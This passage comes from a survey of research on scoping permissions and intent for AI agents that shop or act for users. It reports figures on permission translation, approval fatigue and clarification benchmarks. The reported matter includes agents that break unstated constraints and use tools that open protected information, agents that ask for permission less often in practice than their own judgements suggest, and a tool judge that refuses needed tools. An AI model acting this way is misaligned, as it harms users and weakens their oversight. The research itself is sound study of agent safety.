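| Buying a $285 racket that can go back for $10 postage | $10 | 80% |
| Buying the same racket in a final sale | $285 | 99.3% |
| Paying a $500 deposit with no refund | $500 | 99.6% |
| Buying a $1 song with no refund | $1 | None, since asking costs more than the mistake |

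The calculation assumes that the user answers correctly when asked. It largely supports Bhatia and Neuman, since the agent needs far more confidence to buy the same racket at the same price if the shop refuses returns. But the size of the loss matters too, since buying the song is as irreversible as paying the deposit, yet the agent needs no confidence to buy it.

### Calibrating the threshold

A score is calibrated if about 90 per cent of the actions scored at 90 per cent fit what the user wanted. Checking this requires knowing which actions fitted. Bhatia and Neuman call the lack of that knowledge the calibration paradox and suspect it may be permanent.

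Scores are hardest to test at the highest thresholds, which apply to irreversible actions, where mistakes do the most harm. For the racket in the final sale, the company has to be confident that its agent is wrong no more than 0.7 per cent of the time. If 2 per cent of users reject purchases that fit what they wanted, because of regret for example, these mistaken complaints will outnumber the real errors. The same 2 per cent hardly matters when the company is checking an 80 per cent threshold. Raising the cutoff to be safe makes the agent ask more questions, which increases prompt fatigue.

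Surapani and colleagues describe an arrangement that doesn't need a calibrated score. The agent can perform low-risk reads with a narrow credential and a log, the server checks medium-risk operations, and the agent must ask the user about payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Developers can apply this today, but an agent that asks about every payment is little use to someone who wants it to shop while they are away. One compromise is to follow these tiers by default and use the score only to skip questions about cheap, returnable purchases, where an error in the score does little harm.

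### Passing the score to another company

Many tasks involve agents from more than one company. In Bhatia and Neuman's main example, a user asks a personal assistant to secure a rental flat. The assistant may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit. The deposit takes the flat off the market but is lost if the application isn't completed. The assistant may also send the required documents, and nothing more. It pays the deposit, then hands the paperwork to an agent run by the letting agency.

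The credential can carry the two permissions, and the agency can check them. Suppose the assistant also attaches a score of 94 per cent. The assistant's company keeps the conversation and the reasoning behind that score. The agency can trust the score without checking it, try to recompute it without the user's words, or ask for the conversation, which might reveal the highest rent the user would pay.

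Bhatia and Neuman conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the recipient trusts it naively, because a recipient without a score knows it must judge for itself. Patil's system avoids this problem by having one trusted service check every handoff, but this works only if all the agents' owners accept that service.

Lenders, however, can rely on credit scores without seeing all the evidence behind them because they later find out who repays. A letting agency could similarly record how many applications with a score of 94 per cent end in a dispute. It would need a long history with the same assistant, and disputes are a poorer signal than missed payments, for the same reasons that user feedback is. A recipient with that history could still learn something from a bare score, but one without it would learn almost nothing. Bhatia and Neuman also conjecture that it may be impossible in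 principle to transfer such trust without the underlying data.

They would require the sender either to attach a cryptographic summary of its evidence or to drop the score, but they don't know whether an adequate summary is possible. A zero-knowledge proof might show that a particular scoring program produced a score of 94 per cent from a transcript with a given hash. That would prevent the sender from inventing the number, but the agency would still need to know how accurate the program is.

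### Recovering from a correct refusal

In the rental example, the agency's agent then demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds the permission and stops the process. The user's data is safe, but the application is incomplete and the deposit is lost. A person in the same position could have negotiated, complained to a manager or decided that the flat was worth the intrusion, but the monitor stopped the process without consulting the user.

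Bhatia and Neuman propose building recovery into the credential. Databases have long used a method called a saga, which pairs each step of a process with a compensating action that runs if a later step fails. A travel system might cancel a flight if it can't book the hotel. Some agent systems already do this, but they keep the compensating actions in the agent's plan, which the letting agency's agent never sees. Bhatia and Neuman would therefore attach the compensating action to the permission when the credential is created. A permission to reserve $500 on the user's card could include an instruction for whoever holds it to release the money if the application stops.

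For this to work, every agent that holds part of the authority must be notified that the application has stopped. Some credentials are useful because a recipient can verify them without contacting the issuer, but that recipient may not receive notice of the cancellation. The system also cannot simply rerun the agent from an earlier point, because a language model may write a slightly different request the second time.

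Some losses also have no compensating action. A bank can release reserved money, but the credential can't recover a forfeited deposit or make someone forget a document they have read. In these cases, Bhatia and Neuman want the system, before it stops, to tell the user briefly what it has completed and undone, what is still pending and what is irreversible, so that the user can choose which loss to accept. They don't know what it should do if the user is asleep. The assistant could avoid some of these dilemmas by getting the agency's list of required documents before it pays.

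Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy recovery will make developers careless. If refunds reverse most mistakes, a developer may let the agent act with less confidence so that it asks users fewer questions. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else bears the losses.

In the threshold formula, though, it can be right to lower the requirement when mistakes become easier to undo. If a shop starts accepting returns, L falls from $285 to $10 and the threshold falls from 99.3 to 80 per cent. But the threshold will be too low if the developer leaves out costs that fall on others. If each return also costs the shop $15, the full loss is $25 and the threshold should be 92 per cent, so a developer who counts only the customer's $10 postage will let the agent guess too often.

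To counter the moral hazard, Bhatia and Neuman propose that every triggered recovery should permanently lower the reputation score of the agent that caused it, even if the recovery undid all the damage. They compare this to aviation, where safety programmes record near misses. But aviation reporting schemes often protect the people who report, whereas a reputation penalty gives an agent's developer a reason to avoid triggering a recovery. Bhatia and Neuman present the moral hazard as a hypothesis they haven't measured, and note that researchers still dispute the similar claim that safer cars lead people to drive less carefully.

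## Whether instructions become correct rules and whether users notice errors

A signed constraint reflects the user's request only if the agent translated the request correctly or the user caught the mistake before signing. Several research groups have measured how often software gets the translation right, mostly using office tasks and company policies instead of shopping. They counted permissions, which are easier to mark as right or wrong than product choices.

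### Excess permissions and missing permissions

Surapani and colleagues point out that a user who writes "triage these tickets" has stated a goal, and a model has to work out which operations that goal involves. The system may grant permissions that the task doesn't need (excess permissions) or fail to grant ones that it does need (missing permissions).

Missing and excess permissions should be counted separately because they do different damage. If a permission is missing, the agent fails at the task or has to interrupt the user, so somebody soon notices. An excess permission may have no effect for months, until an attacker exploits it or the model uses it by mistake. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to examine which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as how the agent behaved. Both counts are also needed because a system can avoid missing permissions by granting everything,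 or avoid excess permissions by granting nothing.

Combining the counts into one score can hide a large difference. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested three programs that predict from a task description which permissions the task needs. The dataset has 600 synthetic requests from six departments of a fictional company, with 15 possible permissions, such as reading the database or emailing outsiders. Noyan gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, six worked examples. He trained the other two programs, RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model that a company can run itself, and a simple word-frequency baseline, on 500 of the requests and kept the remaining 100 for the test.

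| Program | Tasks with an excess permission | Tasks with a missing permission | Combined score (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency baseline | 33% | 43% | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.886 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.881 |

The combined score averages precision, the share of granted permissions that the task needed, with recall, the share of needed permissions that the program granted. The two language models score almost the same, but Claude Haiku would give the agent too much authority in 42 of the 100 tasks, while RoBERTa-large would obstruct 21. Each percentage point here is one task, so small differences mean little.

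Both models attach a confidence value to each permission, and a stricter cutoff reduces excess permissions but leaves more needed ones missing. Before the experiments, Noyan decided that real deployment would require fewer than 10 per cent of tasks to have a missing permission and a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any of the six cutoff settings. Claude Haiku came closest on missing permissions, at 10 per cent of tasks, but its precision at that setting was only about 0.70.

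### Matching requests to tools

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) puts the check in the authorisation server. A trusted intermediary passes the user's original request to the server. When the agent asks for access to a tool, a language model on the server judges whether the tool suits the user's request, and the token covers only the tools judged suitable.

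To test this, the researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public collections of tools, including those of GitHub and Wikipedia. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote tasks that need one, two or three tools. They then simulated agents that ask for the right tools and others that ask for wrong ones. Most of the wrong tools came from the same collection as the right ones, so they were at least somewhat plausible. GPT-4o also acted as the judge.

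| Tools the task needs | Needed tools refused | Wrong tools approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | about 7% |
| Two | 18% | about 10% |
| Three | 43% | about 13% |

El Helou and colleagues report precision rather than the measure in the last column. That measure can be calculated from their figures if half of the requests were for wrong tools, as their accuracy figures imply.

The refusals compound, because a task usually fails if any of its tools is unavailable. If the judge approved each of three needed tools independently with a probability of 0.57, about 81 per cent of tasks would lack at least one of them. The measured share was 78 per cent.

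The results depend heavily on how people phrase their requests. On three-tool tasks from Toucan, an existing dataset, the same judge refused only 14 per cent of the needed tools, although by the same calculation it approved about 21 per cent of the wrong ones. Toucan's tasks often list their steps. One is to find all records of a drug, then the laboratory tests linked to it, then the notes on each test. For ASTRA, the researchers had told GPT-4o to make the connection between task and tool hard to see. Many people who use an agent to save effort will write requests closer to ASTRA's tasks, though perhaps less obscure. GPT-4o is also an old model by 2026 standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

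*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) chooses the permissions before the agent starts, without using a large language model. A small trained model converts the request and each tool's description into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. The system then grants up to k of the tools closest to the request. Veski and colleagues tested several values of k on ASTRA tasks. No task needed more than three of the 1,217 available tools.

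| Maximum number of permissions (k) | Tasks with every needed permission | Granted permissions that the task didn't need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 5 | 80.7% | 57.7% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 75.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 86.9% |
| 60 | 96.9% | 95.4% |

With k at 10, about nine in ten tasks can go ahead, but three quarters of the permissions granted are unnecessary. Veski and colleagues report in their abstract that the system reduces unnecessary privileges by 99.5 per cent. Both figures are correct because the agent receives at most ten of 1,217 permissions, and so holds very few of the unnecessary ones it would have with all of the user's access. Which figure matters more depends on what the unnecessary permissions allow, since nine to read public pages are less dangerous than one to delete a code repository. Noyan weights permissions by risk for this reason, whereas Veski and colleagues count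 them equally.

They also asked the language model gpt-oss-120b to pick the permissions directly. It found every needed permission for 37.4 per cent of tasks and none for 53.0 per cent. The model first had to choose the relevant services from short descriptions and then the tools within them. If it chose the wrong services, it could not find the right tool, so the two-step procedure may explain part of its poor result.

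Even when an agent is given exactly the right tools, its credential leaves out most of the request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a scope that lets an agent call a bank's transfer function but can't express "transfer $100 to Bob". A newer extension of OAuth can include such details, but each call then needs its own scope, and the user must again confirm every step. Zhu and Wang's models also most often made mistakes in their certificates on the details that scopes omit, namely amounts and records.

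### Translating written policies

Company policies should be easier to translate than requests, because they are meant as rules. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tested this in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, using 714 sentences from four public datasets. For each sentence, an open-weight language model fills in a form recording who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. Ordinary code then turns the forms into a policy.

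The resulting rules matched the meaning of 95.7 per cent of the sentences and contained errors for the other 31. Habib and colleagues judged the matches themselves, without knowing which of several competing systems had produced each rule. When they required an exact match with rules written by a human annotator, the system scored between 30 and 64 per cent, depending on the dataset. Much of this gap is harmless, because an exact comparison counts even "appointment_details" as wrong if the annotator wrote "appointment_detail".

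At an error rate of 4.3 per cent per sentence, a policy of 20 sentences has only about a 40 per cent chance of containing no errors, if errors are independent. Checking that the finished policy is well formed catches few errors. For example, if a sentence lets a clerk see a patient's identification number but the rule gives the clerk the patient's whole record, the rule is wrong but still well formed. Habib and colleagues' earlier system had five such structural tests, which caught only 9.2 per cent of the errors the researchers had deliberately inserted.

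Their new system checks the meaning by back-translation. It writes each rule as an English sentence, and a separate call to a language model judges whether the original sentence states that rule. A few simple tests look for other signs of misreading. Together, these checks flagged 10.5 per cent of the 714 sentences, or about 75, including 26 of the 31 errors. A reviewer therefore reads about 75 sentences instead of all 714 and finds an error in about one in three. This uses a person's attention better than a long series of prompts that are nearly all fine. If the reviewer corrects every flagged error, five remain, or 0.7 per cent of the sentences.

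Even when a language model translates a sentence into a rule correctly, the rule can go wrong if the software that enforces it can't express all of it. Habib and colleagues export their policies to the Policy Machine, software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that can't check conditions. Suppose a policy lets students register for a course until a deadline. The normal export keeps the deadline only as a comment, which creates an excess permission because students could register at any time. A stricter export leaves out every conditional permission, which creates a missing permission because students couldn't register at all.

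All of these measurements need correct answers to compare against. *AutoCedar* (2026), which concerns translation into the policy language Cedar, notes that existing collections of written requirements don't come with correct policies. It therefore created 200 test cases in reverse. For each one, it compiled a formal specification into a policy and had a language model rewrite the specification as an ordinary requirement. ASTRA also works in reverse, from tools to tasks. This guarantees that a right answer exists and that the text was written to fit it, whereas a parent who asks for "a racket and some balls" doesn't start from a rule. The error rates show how well software recovers a rule that the text implies, so they probably understate errors on requests that leave out something important.

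### What approval rates can show

South and colleagues have the user review the translated rules before the agent starts, but warn that users may miss subtle errors. People also often grant too many permissions when they set them themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8 per cent had more permissions than they needed.

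Prompt fatigue makes this worse. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too many permissions. The commercial agents they tried tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission setting covered, and they found no way to approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions for the browser. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked often by default but also seemed to use AI reviewers, which reduce the number of prompts but are hard to inspect or control.

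*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* also reports one vendor's figure that users approved 93 per cent of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Careful users should approve most prompts from a good agent, because most of the actions it proposes are sensible, so the high approval rate doesn't show that users were clicking without reading.

A researcher can't tell from the approval rate whether users are paying attention without knowing which prompts deserved a refusal. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts and refuse 70, an approval rate of 93 per cent. If the agent proposed exactly 70 bad actions and the users refused those, their review was perfect. If it proposed 200 bad actions and the users refused prompts at random, they let about 186 of the 200 through. Quick approval can also be sensible when an action is easy to undo, as many code edits are.

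In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read requests such as booking a flight, selected the data they thought the assistant would need, and decided what it could share with which tool. In a quarter of the 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the tool didn't need.

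| The data was | The participant thought it was | Participant agreed to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Needed | 89% |
| Needed | Not needed | 67% |
| Not needed | Needed | 78% |
| Not needed | Not needed | 38% |

When participants wrongly believed that data was needed, they shared it almost as readily as data that really was needed, refusing only about a fifth of these requests. They refused much more often when they recognised that the data was unnecessary, but even then they shared it more than a third of the time. The researchers had asked them about privacy at the start and warned them that the assistant might make mistakes, which should have made them more careful than usual. But nobody's real data was at stake, so they had less reason to be careful.

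Users can share more or less than a tool needs without making a mistake. Participants refused to share a child's name in 65.1 per cent of cases where a tool needed it. Wu and colleagues suggest that many such refusals were deliberate and that a made-up name would sometimes work just as well. Someone who doesn't mind who knows the name of their office chat workspace may also share it with a tool that doesn't need it. The set N of permissions that a task needs can therefore differ from the set W of actions that the user would endorse. A system that matched N perfectly would still sometimes share a child's name against the parent's wishes.

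The study concerns requests for single pieces of data, which are simpler than mandates. None of the studies described here directly tested how many people notice a mistranslated limit or product in a mandate before signing it.

### Predicting the answer instead of asking

If people answer permission prompts consistently, software could learn their preferences and answer for them. Wu and colleagues built such a predictor using data from the same study. It combines OpenAI's o3-mini model, which is given a description of the user and their past decisions, with collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's decisions from those of similar users. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 of the participants.

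The predictor was right 85.1 per cent of the time. Participants had agreed to share in 69 per cent of these decisions, however, so a program that always answered "share" would already have scored 69 per cent. Accuracy alone therefore makes the predictor look better than it is, and the two kinds of error again need separate counts:

| Past decisions available | Accuracy | Data the user refused to share, but the predictor would share | Data the user agreed to share, but the predictor would withhold |
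|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| From 1–4 requests | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| From 4–16 requests | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without any of a user's past decisions, the predictor is slightly less accurate than always answering "share", though it protects most of the data users want to keep private. Adding a few past decisions improves it considerably. Even with the full history, it would share about one in seven of the items the user had refused to share.

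The predictor also outputs a confidence level. If it answers only when that level is very high, its accuracy rises to 94.4 per cent, but it answers only 25.9 per cent of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would answer 259 and get about 15 wrong, and the user would have to answer the other 741. If it answered all 1,000, the user would see no prompts, but it would get about 149 wrong.

The predictor's accuracy exceeded 90 per cent for about a third of the users but averaged 69.7 per cent for the least predictable fifth. Those users had less history on average, and their choices tended to differ more between areas of life. One of them shared freely for travel and health but refused for shopping and finance, and the predictor was right about that person only 49 per cent of the time.

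The predictor's accuracy also varied with the kind of data. It made no mistakes about fitness goals or hobbies, but it was 59.1 per cent accurate on payment details and would have withheld 87.5 per cent of those that users were willing to share. Withholding too much is the cautious error, but a shopping agent with this predictor would have to ask about the card at nearly every checkout.

Wu and colleagues scored the predictor only on decisions where the participant had answered "always share" or "never share". Participants could also answer yes or no for now and ask the assistant to check again next time, which they did for more than half of the requests on average. The test leaves out these requests, which are probably harder to predict. Even if the prediction were correct, acting on it without checking would go against what the user asked for.

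### Consequences for the four positions

Credentials that carry only broad, standing permissions avoid most translation errors, because nobody has to translate each request, but they give agents more authority than they need. In Noyan's experiment, compared with granting everything, limiting agents to the permissions their department might need removed only 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted permissions. Adding the task classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent, although that figure also counts needed permissions that the classifier wrongly removed. Habib and colleagues' results suggest that the projectAlpha procedure is a workable compromise. The user approves a policy once and reuses it many times, so a careful review of the flagged rules is worthwhile.

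Signed constraints are more exposed, because each task brings a new translation and a new approval. Let t be the probability that the agent translates a request correctly, and let d be the probability that the user catches an error. A signed mandate is then correct with probability

t + (1 − t) × d.

If agents translate 90 per cent of instructions correctly (t) and users catch 22 per cent of the errors (d), as they did with unneeded data that they believed was needed, about 92 per cent of mandates are correct, so the user's signature adds only two percentage points. If a better screen raised d to 80 per cent, 98 per cent would be correct. These inputs are illustrative, and agents probably copy a price or the name of a shop more reliably than they choose among a thousand tools. Unless the screen helps the user find mistakes, the signature is weak evidence that the translation was right.

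Back-translation can help, and it gives some support to those who want to preserve the conversation, because the check compares the rule with the user's original words. But it needs those words only until the user signs, and the agent's company could run it without sending them to a shop or binding them to the credential. Using the words to judge each action is riskier. El Helou and colleagues' judge refused 43 per cent of the needed tools in the hardest tasks, even though it had the full request.

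These results best fit the view that intent can only be estimated. Every system that interprets language made errors at a measurable rate, and Wu and colleagues' predictor was more accurate when it was more confident. Predictions of permission choices are also easier to calibrate than predictions of intent, because a company can compare each one with the user's answer. But participants approved most of the unneeded requests that they had misjudged. An assistant that learns from a user's past approvals will learn those mistakes too, and its confidence will grow as the user repeats them.

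## What agents do when instructions are vague

Researchers can count translation errors because their test requests specify a right answer, but a parent's request for "a racket and some balls" may not. If the parent doesn't mention a child, an agent can't tell from the request that the parent wants a junior racket. How much of a user's intent a credential could express depends on how much of it is in the user's instructions.

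### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every situation that could arise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with the objectives engineers give AI systems, and concludes that gaps in both are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten, though it looks complete.

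Several of their reasons why contracts stay incomplete also apply to a shopping request:

- People don't think of every circumstance. The parent hasn't considered that the shop might have only adult rackets in stock.
- Thinking and drafting take effort. A full description of the right racket could take longer to write than the purchase would take.
- Nobody can verify some conditions at a reasonable cost, such as whether a ten-year-old enjoys using a racket.
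- The parties expect to learn more and to renegotiate. The parent assumes that the agent will come back with questions.

The last reason makes it sensible to leave a gap, because a detailed contract would fix choices before anyone had the information to make them well.

People manage with incomplete contracts because the law and shared customs supply implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A human worker with an equivalent contract walks around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so her contract in effect includes an unwritten term about vases.

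Engineers can't just give the robot a rule against breaking things, because the vase doesn't matter if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can consult outside norms as a person would. Language models are trained on a lot of text about such norms, so they can often guess an implied term that the robot would have missed. A verifier that checks a mandate can't guess such terms, because it compares the purchase only with the written conditions.

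Strictly enforcing the written part of an instruction can also make an agent follow the unwritten part less well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic argument against paying teachers according to their students' test scores, because teachers may then neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A price limit isn't a reward, so it needn't have this effect. But a company that rated its shopping agent by how far below the limit it spent would push the agent towards cheap rackets, even unsuitable ones.

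### Reading an instruction as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to reason about gaps in instructions. In its example, an engineer, Alice, expects her robot to encounter only grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward function (a formula that scores the robot's behaviour) that favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which her function doesn't penalise. A robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight in.

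Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the formula, which Alice wrote with grass and dirt in mind, as evidence about what she wants. A formula that also penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every place she considered, so leaving lava out doesn't show that she is indifferent to it.

Let w be one possible account of what Alice really wants, and let w̃ be the objective she wrote for the setting M̃. By Bayes' rule,

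P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w, M̃) × P(w).

P(w) is how plausible the account w was before she wrote anything. P(w̃ | w, M̃) is high if a robot following w̃ in M̃ would behave well by the standard of w. The robot then plans cautiously, avoiding outcomes that would be very bad under a plausible w. In simulated grid worlds, this method substantially outperformed taking the objective literally.

Similar reasoning applies to what a customer leaves out. Suppose that 40 of every 100 people who ask for a first racket are buying for a child, and that 25 of those 40 say so. The other 60 are buying for an adult and don't mention a child. That leaves 75 requests that don't mention a child, 15 of which are for one. An agent that receives such a request should put the chance that it is for a child at 15/75, or 20 per cent. The omission lowers the chance from 40 per cent but doesn't rule out a child. A company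 would have to estimate the real numbers from its own customers.

The method assumes there is a true objective to infer, and more recent theory often does too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models the true objective as an unknown quantity and the stated one as an approximation to it.

### Preferences that form during the choice

Psychologists have long questioned whether people have settled preferences before they choose. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people often work out what they prefer while choosing, so what they choose depends on how the options are presented.

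In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) asked people to choose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240. The group split evenly. A second group could also choose a third camera at about $470, and 57 per cent of them picked the $240 one. If everyone had arrived with a fixed ranking, adding the third camera could not have made the $240 one more popular.

A preference the user has not yet formed is a harder problem for a signed mandate than a fact the user forgot to mention. If the parent forgot to mention the child, a good question before signing could recover that fact. But if the parent has never compared rackets, they may have no view on how much extra a lighter frame is worth. They will form one when they see actual products, and it may depend on which products they see. The parent signs an open mandate before the agent has found those products, so the mandate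 would be incomplete even if it recorded everything in the parent's mind.

It also complicates asking the user what they want. If an agent shows the parent two junior rackets, at $60 and $90, adding a third at $200 may change the parent's answer, because the $90 racket then looks moderately priced. If the agent company earned a commission on the $90 racket, it would have a reason to add the $200 one.

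The argument doesn't apply to everything a user wants. Before looking at any rackets, the parent knows that the child is ten, that lessons start on Saturday and that $900 is too much. Constraints can record the price limit and, if their vocabulary allows, the other facts. Preferences are most likely to form late when the user has to make trade-offs between unfamiliar products. A closed mandate avoids this problem because the user signs after seeing the exact cart, but the user has to be present to sign.

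### When to ask

The confidence thresholds for acting without asking follow from a simple rule. If p is the chance that the agent's choice suits the user, L the loss if it doesn't, and c the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c.

In the example of the 75 customers who mention no child, an adult racket has a p of 0.8 if it suits everyone who is buying for an adult. With c at $2, the rule gives:

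| Racket | Loss if unsuitable (L) | Expected loss without asking | Gain from asking | Confidence above which asking isn't worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable | $15 | $3 | $1 | 87% |
| Non-returnable | $120 | $24 | $22 | 98% |

The agent should ask in both cases, although for the returnable racket, asking is only slightly better than buying without asking. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption costs them $5, the agent should buy the returnable racket without asking but still ask about the other one.

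*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking the user: the interruption, the delay while the work is paused, and the loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. The delay can matter most if the user is on a long flight and the racket has to arrive by Friday.

The rule also assumes that asking always prevents an unsuitable purchase. But an agent might ask about the colour when it should have asked about the player, or the user might not have a preference yet. Let s be the chance that asking prevents an unsuitable purchase the agent would otherwise have made. The agent should then ask only when s × (1 − p) × L > c. If s is one half, asking about the returnable racket saves $1.50 on average, which is less than the $2 it costs to ask. Asking about the non-returnable one still saves $12 on average.

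### Experiments with missing information

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its words and the available context don't determine one intended course of action. By this definition, the same request can be vague for one agent and clear for another that has more context. For example, a parent can give fewer details to an agent that has read the tennis coach's email about Saturday.

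*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when different kinds of information are missing. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder or transcribing audio. Each task has one full set of instructions and six weaker sets, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. Agents could ask for clarification but received no reply, and graders always judged the results against the full instructions.

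| Missing from the instructions | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Most agents didn't finish the task when the instructions left out the goal. When the constraints were missing instead, agents finished as often as before, but every completed run broke at least one of them. An agent is likely to detect a missing goal because it can't determine what to produce, but it can easily overlook a missing prohibition because it can finish the task without one.

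Nobody had told the agents the rules, so the 4.7 per cent doesn't show that they were reckless. Huang and colleagues also gave them tools whose use would break those rules, such as tools for opening protected information. A careful person might have hesitated over some of these, but probably couldn't have guessed every restriction. The agents did much better when the constraints were present but ambiguous, keeping to them in 46.6 per cent of runs.

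This supports signing constraints, because a verifier enforces a prohibition whether or not the agent notices it. But someone has to think of the prohibition first, and *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off-limits.

Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped. Wherever an agent had asked for clarification, they replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the fully specified task. When the goal was missing, this raised the share of runs that did both from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent. When the constraints were missing, it raised the share that kept to them only from 4.7 to 9.4 per cent, because agents rarely asked about rules they hadn't seen.

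How often an agent asked for clarification depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of underspecified runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. A company may therefore be able to make its agent ask more often by changing only the harness.

### How well agents ask

Pu and colleagues made 285 task variants by removing information from the instructions in three existing benchmarks, and gave agents a simulated user who could answer questions about the missing information. The results below are for 100 variants from MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and show the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of three attempts.

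| Model | Full instructions | Information removed, no questions | Information removed, questions allowed | Attempts in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

By asking questions, Claude Opus recovered a little over half of what it had lost, though it asked in only about three quarters of attempts. GPT-5.2 asked almost every time, and asked more questions each time, but recovered a similar amount. Across the three benchmarks, a language model judge found needless questions in 38 per cent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Gemini 3 Flash more often asked too little.

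The agents asked fewer questions when the instructions described the user as busy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the user was described as waiting to help, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. The improvement in task progress from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, although each question added more progress on average.

It is less clear whether a vague phrase is worse than no information. Pu and colleagues found that agents often made confident mistakes when given phrases like "the file", whereas removing the detail entirely could alert them that something was missing. Huang and colleagues found that, on average, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was vague. The two groups used different tasks, and Pu and colleagues compared the ways of removing detail on only one model.

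*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested newer models and separated asking for a missing fact from asking for permission. Ten models judged 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. Many scenarios came in pairs meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is to move a thumbnail to the trash in one scenario and to delete it permanently in the other.

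Making the action irreversible reduced the share of trials in which a model chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Both changes increase L, so every model responded to irreversibility in the direction the rule recommends. About half of these pairs also changed something else by accident, so the exact figures are unreliable.

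Pochampally then had the models carry out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. Every model asked for permission less often than it had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5 per cent of its judgements but ended only 4.2 per cent of the tasks with a question. The cause is uncertain because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model was shown a proposed action. But a company that measures caution by having its model judge proposed actions may considerably overestimate how often its agent will check with users.

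When an agent did ask, Pochampally replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The agent then acted 97.5 per cent of the time if the question was a simple request for permission. The rate fell to 75.0 per cent for questions that mixed permission with a missing fact, 65.0 per cent for those that offered an alternative and 33.3 per cent for those about timing. "Yes" doesn't answer a question such as "Shall I buy the junior racket, or would you like to wait for the sale?" These figures measure how often the agent went ahead, not how often the result suited the user, but they suggest that s depends heavily on how the agent phrases its question.

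Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy determined when to act and when to ask, and they decided correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time. They therefore have more trouble with unstated rules than with written ones, which is another reason to write down whatever the user can state.

Prompting a model to ask more may not be enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Its method, CIGAsk, trains a model with one reward for asking when a query is ambiguous and another for questions whose answers make the correct response more likely. This requires a known correct response to every training query. Unlike a factual question, the choice of a racket may not have one until the parent has compared a few.

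### Which permitted product the agent picks

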